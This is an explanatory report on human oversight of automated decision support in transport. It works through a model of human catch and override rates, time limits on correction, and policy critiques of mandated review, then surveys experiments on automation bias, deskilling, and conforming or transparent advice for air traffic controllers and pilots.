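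Seeing the advice can also change what the supervisor would have decided alone, so Strigini and colleagues prefer a formula that uses only two rates: how often the person fails when the machine is right, and how often the person fails when it is wrong. With the starting figures, these rates are 1% and 52%, and the overall failure rate is again 2.02% (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 52%). An organisation could estimate both rates from a trial without measuring noticing and deciding separately.

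The 52% would not explain why people fail. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues warn in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that the label "over-reliance" can lead to remedies that miss the cause. For example, a controller might overlook an unflagged conflict because checking the tool's list has replaced the habit of scanning the whole display, and telling the controller to trust the tool less wouldn't restore that habit.

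One way to keep the two judgements independent is to ask for the person's decision before revealing the software's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten existing datasets, none of them from transport, it was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary AI advice. But it did worse when the AI was wrong, and human supervisors are there to catch those errors.

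The formula assumes two possible answers and independent errors. With w = 2%, it gives about 4 errors per thousand if each person errs 5% of the time, but 46 if each errs 20%. The procedure also requires a second person and time for both to think, so it suits planning tomorrow's traffic better than resolving a conflict six minutes away.

### The time condition

In the model, the supervisor can still correct every error they catch. In practice, the supervisor has to notice the error, understand it, decide what to do and act before harm occurs. A controller may see within seconds that a recommended turn looks odd, but it can take much longer to work out whether the turn is justified or based on a bad wind forecast, especially if the controller has not been actively following the traffic.

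These times vary from case to case. Suppose the total time for the four steps is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 30 seconds. In the table, the supervisor is the more skilled one, with h = 5%, and an error caught too late counts as missed.

| Time left before harm | Share of corrections that arrive in time | Share of errors caught in time | Joint errors per 1,000 | System alone |
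|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 99.6% | 60% | 11.1 | 20 |
| 120 seconds | 75% | 45% | 13.9 | 20 |
| 90 seconds | 37% | 22% | 18.2 | 20 |
| 60 seconds | 9% | 5% | 21.4 | 20 |

The supervisor nearly halves the errors when three minutes are left but adds errors when only one is left, because few corrections then arrive in time while the unnecessary overrides continue. The one-minute figure understates the added errors, since it assumes that a controller who rejects good advice that late can still carry out something else.

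Earlier recommendations would leave more time for review, but more of them would be wrong because they would rely on longer-range predictions. Bainbridge suggested "buying time" with responses that operators have practised until they can do them without thinking. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and argued that engineers should not build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

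### What a supervisor needs

The formulas show whether review works, but not what an employer has to provide. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can change the outcome. A traffic manager who can release held flights has this power, but someone who can only watch does not, and neither does someone whose objections nobody acts on.
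- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and follow through, which includes staying attentive. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Causal power and epistemic access roughly correspond to being able to correct an error and to notice it. Self-control and intentions make the job itself relevant. Traffic managers whose employer judges them mainly on delays may hesitate to hold flights even when they see an overload coming. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example from hiring, where the same person has to choose the best candidates and check the software for unfairness.

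Accountability may make people check more carefully because they have to justify their actions, but a compulsory report after each override could discourage them from rejecting advice they know to be wrong. In the model, such a rule might lower both r and d. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) supports the four conditions and adds that a motivating, satisfying job may encourage the right intentions.

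Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, though they caution against applying this definition to the law. A controller who had neither the information nor the time to prevent a collision would therefore not be morally responsible for failing to prevent it. People seem to feel similarly, since participants in *Don't blame me* (2026) who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash and less causally connected to it.

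The conditions contain no thresholds. Sterz and colleagues left them vague on purpose because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. The drawback is that an employer can declare the conditions met without measuring anything.

### When required review protects a bad system

Green (2021) worries about a similar possibility in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

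Green first argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They accept bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the advice do little to help them tell the two apart. Requiring human review therefore does little to prevent harm. But it reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who made the final decision rather than on the managers and vendors who chose the system.

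The model's starting figures illustrate the false reassurance. Suppose an agency would refuse to run a system unsupervised if it erred more than 1% of the time, but accepts one that errs 2% of the time because it expects a supervisor to catch half the errors. If the supervisor decides badly after overriding the system, the agency ends up with 20.2 errors per thousand instead of the 10 it was willing to accept.

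Green illustrates shifted blame with a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The vendors and the police chief blamed the human investigation, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The argument's weakest point is that its evidence may not extend to transport. Green draws largely on courts, policing and welfare. A judge may never learn whether a decision was right, whereas controllers train for years on one task and often see the result of a turn within minutes. Newer research is mixed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes, but in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions on a set of difficult questions. People can evidently supervise AI well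 in some jobs, but success in one job is little evidence that they will succeed in another.

Green's main recommendation is to require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. This recommendation holds even if review sometimes works. A transport operator could apply the same principle by measuring d, r and h with its own staff before relying on them to catch errors. If a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, Green would have the operator improve it or stop using it.

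### Review over weeks as well as minutes

Green's criticism concerns people who judge an algorithm's output when it appears. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, as a set of activities that different people carry out over different periods.

They distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, which requires someone who is still aware of the traffic situation. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. In the model, the supervisor with h = 5% achieves synergy, because the combined 11 errors per thousand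 are fewer than the 20 the system would make alone and the 50 the supervisor would make alone. A supervisor with the same catch rate but h = 20% does not achieve it.

The framework also divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many of them, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Gaube and colleagues' worked template for air traffic control fills in the layers as follows.

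| Layer | Who does it | What they examine | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and facility supervisors | Alerts, predicted paths and recommendations, compared with other information in the room | Continuously | Accept, change or override advice; switch off a function; call technical support |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and AI developers | Error patterns, accepted and rejected recommendations, incident reports | For example weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Retrain or redesign the software; change how staff use it |
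| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audits, logs and incident reports, compared with the regulations | Periodically, and after incidents or system changes | Demand evidence; order corrections; suspend a system |

The template is an illustration by researchers who know the field, not a test in a working control centre. It lists heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controllers and facility supervisors as reasons real-time oversight can fail. It also describes infeasible oversight as extremely rare in air traffic control. That seems too optimistic if feasible means being able to prevent harm, because the controllers in Washington got warnings only about 20 seconds before the collision.

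Review at the systemic layer is one reply to Bainbridge and Green, because review over weeks can catch errors that nobody could catch in minutes. Suppose a tool overestimates the gap between arriving aircraft by half a mile on average, and its individual predictions vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2 miles. No controller could detect the bias from a single prediction. After 400 arrivals, the standard error of the average is 2/√400 = 0.1 miles, so the bias is five times the standard error and easy to see. At 60 arrivals a day, that takes about a week.

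The people doing this review also avoid several of the problems Bainbridge described. They don't need to keep a mental picture of current traffic, and they can replay a case as often as they like. They can use computers to compare predictions with what happened, instead of only judging whether a recommendation looked acceptable.

Slow review finds errors too late to protect the flights they affect. If a software update makes one more recommendation in a thousand wrong, and a control centre receives 500 recommendations a day, about 15 more wrong ones will reach controllers before a monthly review. This is tolerable only if other safeguards make each error survivable. The review will also miss a fault that appears only once, in unusual weather, because a single case shows no pattern.

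Human review also depends on good records. Acceptance rates alone are not enough, because a controller may have accepted a wrong recommendation. Anonymous votes, like those in DB InfraGO's pilot, make it hard to find out why someone objected. For planning tools, records can show whether a demand forecast was accurate, but not what would have happened if held flights had left on time.

Success in the systemic layer can weaken the case for real-time review. Suppose that the monthly reviews halve the system's error rate from 2% to 1%, while the supervisor's d, r and h stay at their starting figures. The joint total falls from 20.2 to 15.1 errors per thousand, but the system alone would make only 10. The control centre could detect this by recording what happened after each override. It could then give its supervisors more practice in deciding alone, or advise them to override only when they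 have information that the software lacks.

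## Experiments on noticing wrong advice

A control centre's records seldom show how many wrong recommendations its staff caught, because often nobody knows which ones were wrong. In an experiment, researchers plant the errors, so they can count how many people notice them. Most of these experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without enough checking. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, which is an error of omission.

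### Students on a simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors on the same task. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red.

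Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a directive that contradicted the instruments on another six.

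| Events | Number | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't report, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives, although they could have detected each error by checking the instruments. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six. The 6.0 for the group without the aid is the total minus the first two rows. These students received no directives, so they couldn't follow a wrong one.

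The paper's abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it. That holds for the 12 events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that students would trust a less reliable aid just as much.

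Supervisors can apparently stop checking a tool even when they know it makes mistakes. On average, the students thought that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when 94% were. Those who thought it often gave wrong directives made fewer errors of commission (a correlation of −0.44), and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task made more (0.66).

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error, although the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive didn't help, and neither did telling students that they had to verify. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but nothing reduced errors of omission. One likely reason is that a missing directive,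 unlike a wrong one, gives a person nothing to check.

### Professional pilots and controllers

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a test in which professional pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. An employer therefore can't rely on a questionnaire to find out whether staff check a tool's advice.

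Following a recommendation isn't evidence of bias by itself, since people might have made the same choice without it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues (2024) included a comparison group in *Beyond Recommendations*. They put 32 pilots from four German airlines in a simulator with a tablet that showed a table comparing possible diversion airports. The comparison group saw only the table, while the other pilots also saw the software's recommendations.

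In one scenario, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software recommends Casablanca. Pilots the researchers consulted beforehand said they would rather land in Europe, so the researchers expected participants to disagree with the software. But 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight in the comparison group. Without that group, the result would have looked like strong automation bias.

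Another scenario did show a difference. A power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the software recommends Hanover. This plan is weak because many other flights bound for Hamburg will also divert to Hanover, which may fill up. The software had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

Six of the eight pilots who saw only the recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of eight in the comparison group. Time pressure can't explain this, because the pilots were in no hurry. The two pilots in the first group who did consider traffic had initially set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. Because the groups were so small, the true increase in risk is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly no increase to a 39-fold increase.

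Air traffic controllers show the same pattern with conflict detection. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts in simulated airspace where pilots chose their own routes. The controllers performed better and had a lower workload when the tool worked, but when it failed, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers who had worked without it.

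In *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (2010), Rovira and Parasuraman tested twelve fully qualified controllers in four half-hour scenarios. The controllers detected conflicts faster and more accurately with a reliable tool than without one. With an unreliable tool, they detected 25% of conflicts when its fault was missing them and 50% when its fault was raising false alarms. These percentages are rough because the sample was small, but the loss is large.

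Errors of omission are especially dangerous in air traffic control because a conflict that the tool missed may be anywhere on the display. A controller who receives a bad recommendation is at least looking at the right aircraft.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also do harm by overriding correct advice, and some experiments measure both mistakes. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a ship on a screen to avoid another vessel. Software recommended a left or right turn, and the students could pause the action while they decided.

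In the first experiment, with 72 students, 28 of the 32 recommended turns were correct. The students followed 72% of the correct recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. In the second experiment, with 56 students, 24 of the 32 were correct. The students followed 75% of the correct recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant.

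The joint error formula for yes-or-no advice shows what this means for the outcome. Suppose that rejecting a recommendation always means turning the other way. In the first experiment, the share of bad turns is then:

(4 × 0.68 + 28 × 0.28) / 32 ≈ 33%

The software alone would have been wrong 12.5% of the time. In the second experiment, the students were again wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the software. In both experiments, the students would have done better to follow every recommendation.

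They were also more likely to reject correct advice on the hardest problems, where the two possible turns were difficult to compare. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely more on the software for these problems, and they attribute the opposite result to a loss of trust, since the software made most of its errors on hard problems.

Ship's officers would probably do better than the psychology students did in a 45-minute online session. But the students overrode the software often, and most of their overrides were wrong, which suggests that the number of overrides is a poor measure of vigilance.

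### Tools that do more of the work

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments to compare lower and higher degrees of automation. The degree is higher if a machine does more of the work, or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of gathering data. At higher degrees, people had less work and performed better as long as the automation worked. When it failed, they knew less about the situation and performed worse. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

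The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Decision support includes tools on both sides of that boundary, such as one that highlights two converging aircraft and one that recommends a turn.

A newer experiment found a smaller loss in performance than the nickname suggests. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height and left the rest to the student. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by itself, which goes beyond decision support. In both groups, the software failed on six of 30 conflicts.

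Students who used the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they didn't resolve significantly fewer of them. A 12-second delay matters little when a controller has three minutes, but it would have taken up more than half of the 20 seconds between the warnings and the collision in Washington.

The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes on a ten-point scale. The odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75 for each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, and by a factor of 1.4 for each such point of fatigue. Supervisors may therefore be least able to catch an error during busy periods, when a tool is most useful.

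The results for trust were inconsistent. Students resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust rose above their own average, but in an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had slowed people down. In the first ship experiment, trust explained only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed advice. Asking staff how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how they use it.

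The lumberjack effect can also be reversed. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants a similar task in which the automation failed only once. Some had highlighting, some had software that resolved conflicts, and some had both. The share who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed than when the conflict-resolving software failed.

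Bowden and colleagues infer that participants relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look. Although it was the simpler tool, its failure removed the cue that would have prompted a search. Participants who had both tools noticed a failure of the conflict-resolving software 23.6 seconds faster if the highlighting still worked. If both failed, more of them missed the conflict than participants who had only the conflict-resolving software. A second tool therefore helps if it can fail separately, but it may make matters worse if both tools take positions from the same faulty radar feed.

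These experiments from 2025 suggest that the degree of automation is a poor guide to risk unless we also know which cues people use to detect problems. They don't overturn the older findings. None of them tested train dispatchers or ship's officers, so they don't show how well either group catches errors today.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

People using an AI aid can do better than they would alone but worse than the aid would alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

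Within this average, the combination tended to beat both people and the AI alone when people were the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The students steering ships fit the second case. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice on it.

The split matches the joint error formula, under which the same supervisor can improve the results of one tool and worsen those of a better one. A software update that improves the tool can therefore move a job from the first case to the second, even if the procedure stays the same.

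But the pooled experiments are a weak basis for predicting what will happen in a control room. Most had nothing to do with transport, and averaging their results gives no extra weight to rare errors that could kill people.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise automation would lose the skills they need to correct it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction with 16 airline pilots. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, and the researchers asked them what they were thinking about during the flight.

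The pilots' hand-flying and scanning of instruments were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand. Many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, work out the next navigation step, or recognise a failed instrument. How well they kept these skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was flying.

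The result partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual control to deteriorate too. It is still worrying for decision support, because a supervisor who reviews recommendations mainly needs the thinking skills. But the researchers tested the pilots only once, so they couldn't determine how good those skills had been before or whether automation caused the problems.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' performance before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help them find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study included only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards.

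The study did not assign doctors to the AI at random, so changes in patients or workloads between the two periods could also explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, these experienced doctors lost part of their skill within months. Controllers do different work and have stricter regular checks, so their skill may not drop by the same amount. A control centre could run the same comparison by testing its staff in a simulator without the tool, before introducing it and at intervals afterwards.

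### What laboratory results can show

The experiments show that people, including professionals, miss errors they could have caught. The experiments are much less reliable for predicting how often this will happen in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Tools fail far more often in the laboratory than most employers would accept.

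| Experiment | Participants | Wrong or missing advice | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | 12 of 100 events | 67 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 airline pilots | 1 of 3 scenarios | About 90 minutes, with an interview |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 72 students | 4 of 32 turns | About 45 minutes |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 56 students | 8 of 32 turns | About 45 minutes |
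| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 students | 6 of 30 conflicts | 90 minutes |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with the United States Military Academy and the general public in which participants classify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. A strength of the design is that participants give their own answer before they see the advice, so the researchers can tell whether it changed their minds. However, four of the eight kinds of advice are wrong, and people who meet errors this often have good reason to look for them.

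Researchers plant so many errors because errors at a realistic rate would take too long to collect. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a controller sees 200 per shift, the controller meets one wrong recommendation every five shifts on average. Measuring a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points requires about 100 wrong recommendations, which would take 500 shifts. Researchers can instead show each participant a single unexpected error, as Bowden and colleagues did, but they then need about 100 people for each version of the tool.

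The two Australian experiments are consistent with people catching a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. When the software failed six times per person, students with highlighting resolved about as many missed conflicts as students with the more automated software, but when it failed only once, participants with highlighting did far worse. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this pattern holds, laboratory catch rates overstate the share of errors people would catch when using a tool that rarely fails.

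Using students probably biases the results in the opposite direction, because they have little skill of their own to fall back on and many take part for course credit. But the results from pilots and controllers rule out inexperience as the whole explanation. Skitka's students also had gauges that were always right, an advantage that controllers often lack.

The sessions are also too short to study the habits that form over months. In the air traffic control simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, the whole scenario lasts 24 minutes and the phase with malfunctioning automation lasts eight. That is enough time to study a person's immediate response to a fault.

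Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical. Only 51 took into account that people's behaviour might change with repeated use. The July 2026 paper proposes measuring four effects separately. In an invented example, controllers make wrong decisions at these rates after six months:

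- 6% if they have never used the tool
- 3% if they are using it for the first time
- 5% if they have used it throughout
- 9% if they have used it throughout and then have to work without it

The immediate effect compares first-time use with never having used the tool, here 3 − 6 = −3 percentage points. The habituation effect compares long use with first-time use, here 5 − 3 = +2 points. These two effects add up to the global effect of having the tool, −1 point. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it, here 9 − 6 = +3 points.

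A one-day trial would measure only the first effect and show that the tool halves errors. After six months, most of that benefit has gone, and the controllers perform worse than before whenever the tool is unavailable. The habituation effect could instead lower the error rate if controllers gradually learn when the tool is wrong. A short trial would then make the tool look worse than it is.

In many trials, each person sees the algorithm's advice on some decisions, chosen at random, but not on others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results if using the tool changes how people decide without it. They propose that some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. A centre could run such a trial in a simulator, so that nobody has to handle live traffic without a tool they have come to depend on.

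Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, so a software update halfway through would be a problem. It also assumes that one person's use of the tool doesn't affect anyone else's decisions. Controllers in the same room hand aircraft to each other and talk about which recommendations to ignore, so a transport trial might have to assign the tool to whole teams or centres.

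## Experiments on designs that help people anticipate and correct

In the experiments described so far, people had to work with the tool they were given. Designers can also change the tool so that supervisors can more easily predict its next recommendation or have more information to work with when it is wrong. Researchers have tested several such changes with controllers, pilots and ship's officers.

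### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Conformance is the degree to which a system solves a problem the way the person supervising it would. A controller who usually turns the later aircraft behind the earlier one should find it easy to anticipate a tool that does the same. Nobody knew how to build software that matched each controller's style, so to test this, the researchers in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) recorded controllers' own solutions and later presented them as a machine's advice.

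Sixteen air traffic controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. About three weeks later, they used what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its recommendations replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers disguised the repeated conflicts by rotating the traffic and renaming the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

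The controllers accepted 75.0% of the recommendations based on their own solutions and 56.6% of those based on a colleague's. They also answered faster when the recommendation was based on their own solution, in 4.9 seconds on average instead of 5.9, though a one-second difference will seldom determine whether an override comes in time.

All of the study's recommendations were workable, so every rejection counted toward r in the joint error formula, the share of good recommendations rejected. Conformance reduced r from 43% to 25%. The study can't show any effect on d, the catch rate, because there were no wrong recommendations to catch.

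Heavy traffic raised acceptance by almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, and Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. An employer therefore can't tell from a rise in acceptance whether the advice suits the controllers or whether they are too busy to check it.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

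The controllers turned down 64 of the 256 recommendations that replayed their own solutions. They may have distrusted advice from a machine, or they may not solve the same conflict the same way each time. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined both explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with 14 Swedish participants (five experienced controllers and nine trainees).

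The researchers told the experienced controllers that some recommendations came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, regardless of the label or of whose style the advice followed. In a questionnaire, two participants said that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Participants also rated the same solutions as somewhat safer and closer to their own when the solutions were labelled as a colleague's. The experiment had too few participants and rejections to settle whether controllers distrust machines, but it does show that experienced staff may accept advice without agreeing with it.

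The trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations made in their own style and 12 of 18 made in a colleague's. The difference was not statistically significant.

The results on consistency are more informative. Each of the 14 participants resolved the same conflict between two aircraft crossing at a right angle four times. Seven always steered the aircraft they were handling behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. But only three participants always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers seem to keep to the same overall plan but vary much more in the details.

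A tool that copied a controller's exact turns would therefore copy some choices the controller might not repeat. A tool that copied only the plan, such as always passing behind, could be easier to anticipate. None of these studies tested that directly, because nobody asked the controllers to predict a recommendation before seeing it.

### When familiar advice is wrong

Westin warns that conformance can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable the system is. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that a conforming system will sometimes reproduce human errors. Together, these problems could seriously weaken human review. For example, if a controller tends to forget about slow-climbing aircraft, a tool with the same flaw will produce plans that look right to that controller.

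The joint error formula gives a rough idea of the possible downside of conformance. In the earlier example, the tool gets 20 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and the supervisor catches 12 of those errors but rejects 49 good recommendations. Suppose a conforming version also makes 20 errors, but the supervisor would have made ten of them too and so catches none of those ten. Suppose also that the supervisor still catches 60% of the other ten, and that conformance reduces the share of good recommendations rejected from 5% to 2%.

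| Tool | Errors missed, per 1,000 | Overrides | Total errors if 5% of overrides go wrong | Total errors if 20% go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 61 | 11.1 | 20.2 |
| Conforming | 14 | 25.6 | 15.3 | 19.1 |

These figures are invented, because nobody has measured how conformance affects the catch rate. They illustrate that the value of conformance depends on the supervisor. It slightly helps the supervisor who decides badly alone, because it prevents many needless overrides. But with the skilled supervisor it raises the total by more than a third, because the overrides it prevents mostly did good.

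Westin and colleagues suggest starting a new tool with high conformance and reducing it as trust develops, so that the tool gradually shows controllers better solutions. This could make a tool easier to introduce. But controllers would learn to trust the tool while it agreed with them, then apply that trust to advice they had little practice in judging. A control centre that tried this would need to include wrong advice in simulator exercises at each stage and check that controllers still caught it.

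### MAHALO: personal, average and optimised advice

The European project MAHALO went beyond replays by using machine learning to generate advice. It also varied transparency, which is how much a system shows of what it perceives, intends and expects, and of how sure it is. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports tests with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses the results of 32.

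Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled the routine traffic and recommended a turn for each conflict. The recommendation came from one of three models:

- a personal model of that controller's habits
- a group model trained on the solutions of many controllers
- an optimised model that ignored controllers' habits and used reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detours

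The controllers could accept the turn or change it, and those in Sweden could also reject it. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a neural network for each controller, so the researchers derived the personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

The effects of conformance differed between the two countries. The table shows how far controllers in each country, given the same conflict, moved the aircraft's planned closest distance from what the software recommended. A smaller change means they stayed closer to the advice.

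| Country | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 miles | 1.52 miles | 0.54 miles |
| Sweden | 0.70 miles | 1.45 miles | 2.02 miles |

Italian controllers changed the optimised advice least and agreed with it most, while Swedish controllers changed it most, likely because the two optimised models behaved very differently. In this conflict, the Italian model aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 miles apart and gave its advice early, while the Swedish model aimed for 10.7 miles and gave its advice later than most of the personal models.

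Controllers generally responded better to optimised advice when its planned distance was close to the one they normally used. Much of their apparent preference for personalised advice may therefore be a preference for their usual distance. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust this distance in a system that otherwise optimises its advice.

An adjustable distance could also help controllers anticipate the tool's recommendations. A controller who has set the distance to 8 miles knows roughly how large a turn to expect, and has a reason to double-check a much larger one. This setting requires far less data than a full model of a person's habits, and the software can still find solutions that the controller would have missed.

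### When more information lowers agreement

MAHALO's simplest display showed only a line for the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third also explained the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no overall effect of transparency, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In one Italian scenario, agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell as the display showed more explanation, while agreement with the group advice rose.

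That isn't necessarily a failure because, as Westin and colleagues point out, controllers who can see the planned distance can compare it with the distance they want. In the same Italian scenario, with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised one typically left the advice unchanged. Those who normally used a different distance changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The extra information apparently led people to act on their own judgement, as a supervisor should.

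The evidence does not yet show that transparency helps people catch errors. The controllers adjusted advice to suit their preferences, and none of the study's seven measures counted how many wrong recommendations they caught. The researchers also made many comparisons between groups of only seven or nine people, so some differences may be due to chance.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into design guidelines. They conclude that transparency isn't required "as long as the system is doing the right thing". This may hold for acceptance, but it is a poor basis for designing human review, because the supervisor is there to catch the system's mistakes.

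Their guidelines are more cautious than that remark. They recommend that a system look for the best solution rather than mainly imitate controllers, and that it explain its choice when it goes against the controller's preference. Explaining only disagreements would save time in a busy sector, but the controller would get no explanation when both controller and tool make the same mistake.

Another guideline is to give controllers advice before they have decided what to do, which avoids wasted work and disagreements with the system. This rules out asking controllers to decide first so that their judgement stays independent, but that procedure suits planning better than urgent conflicts.

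CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less enthusiastic about accepting every proposal without checking it first.

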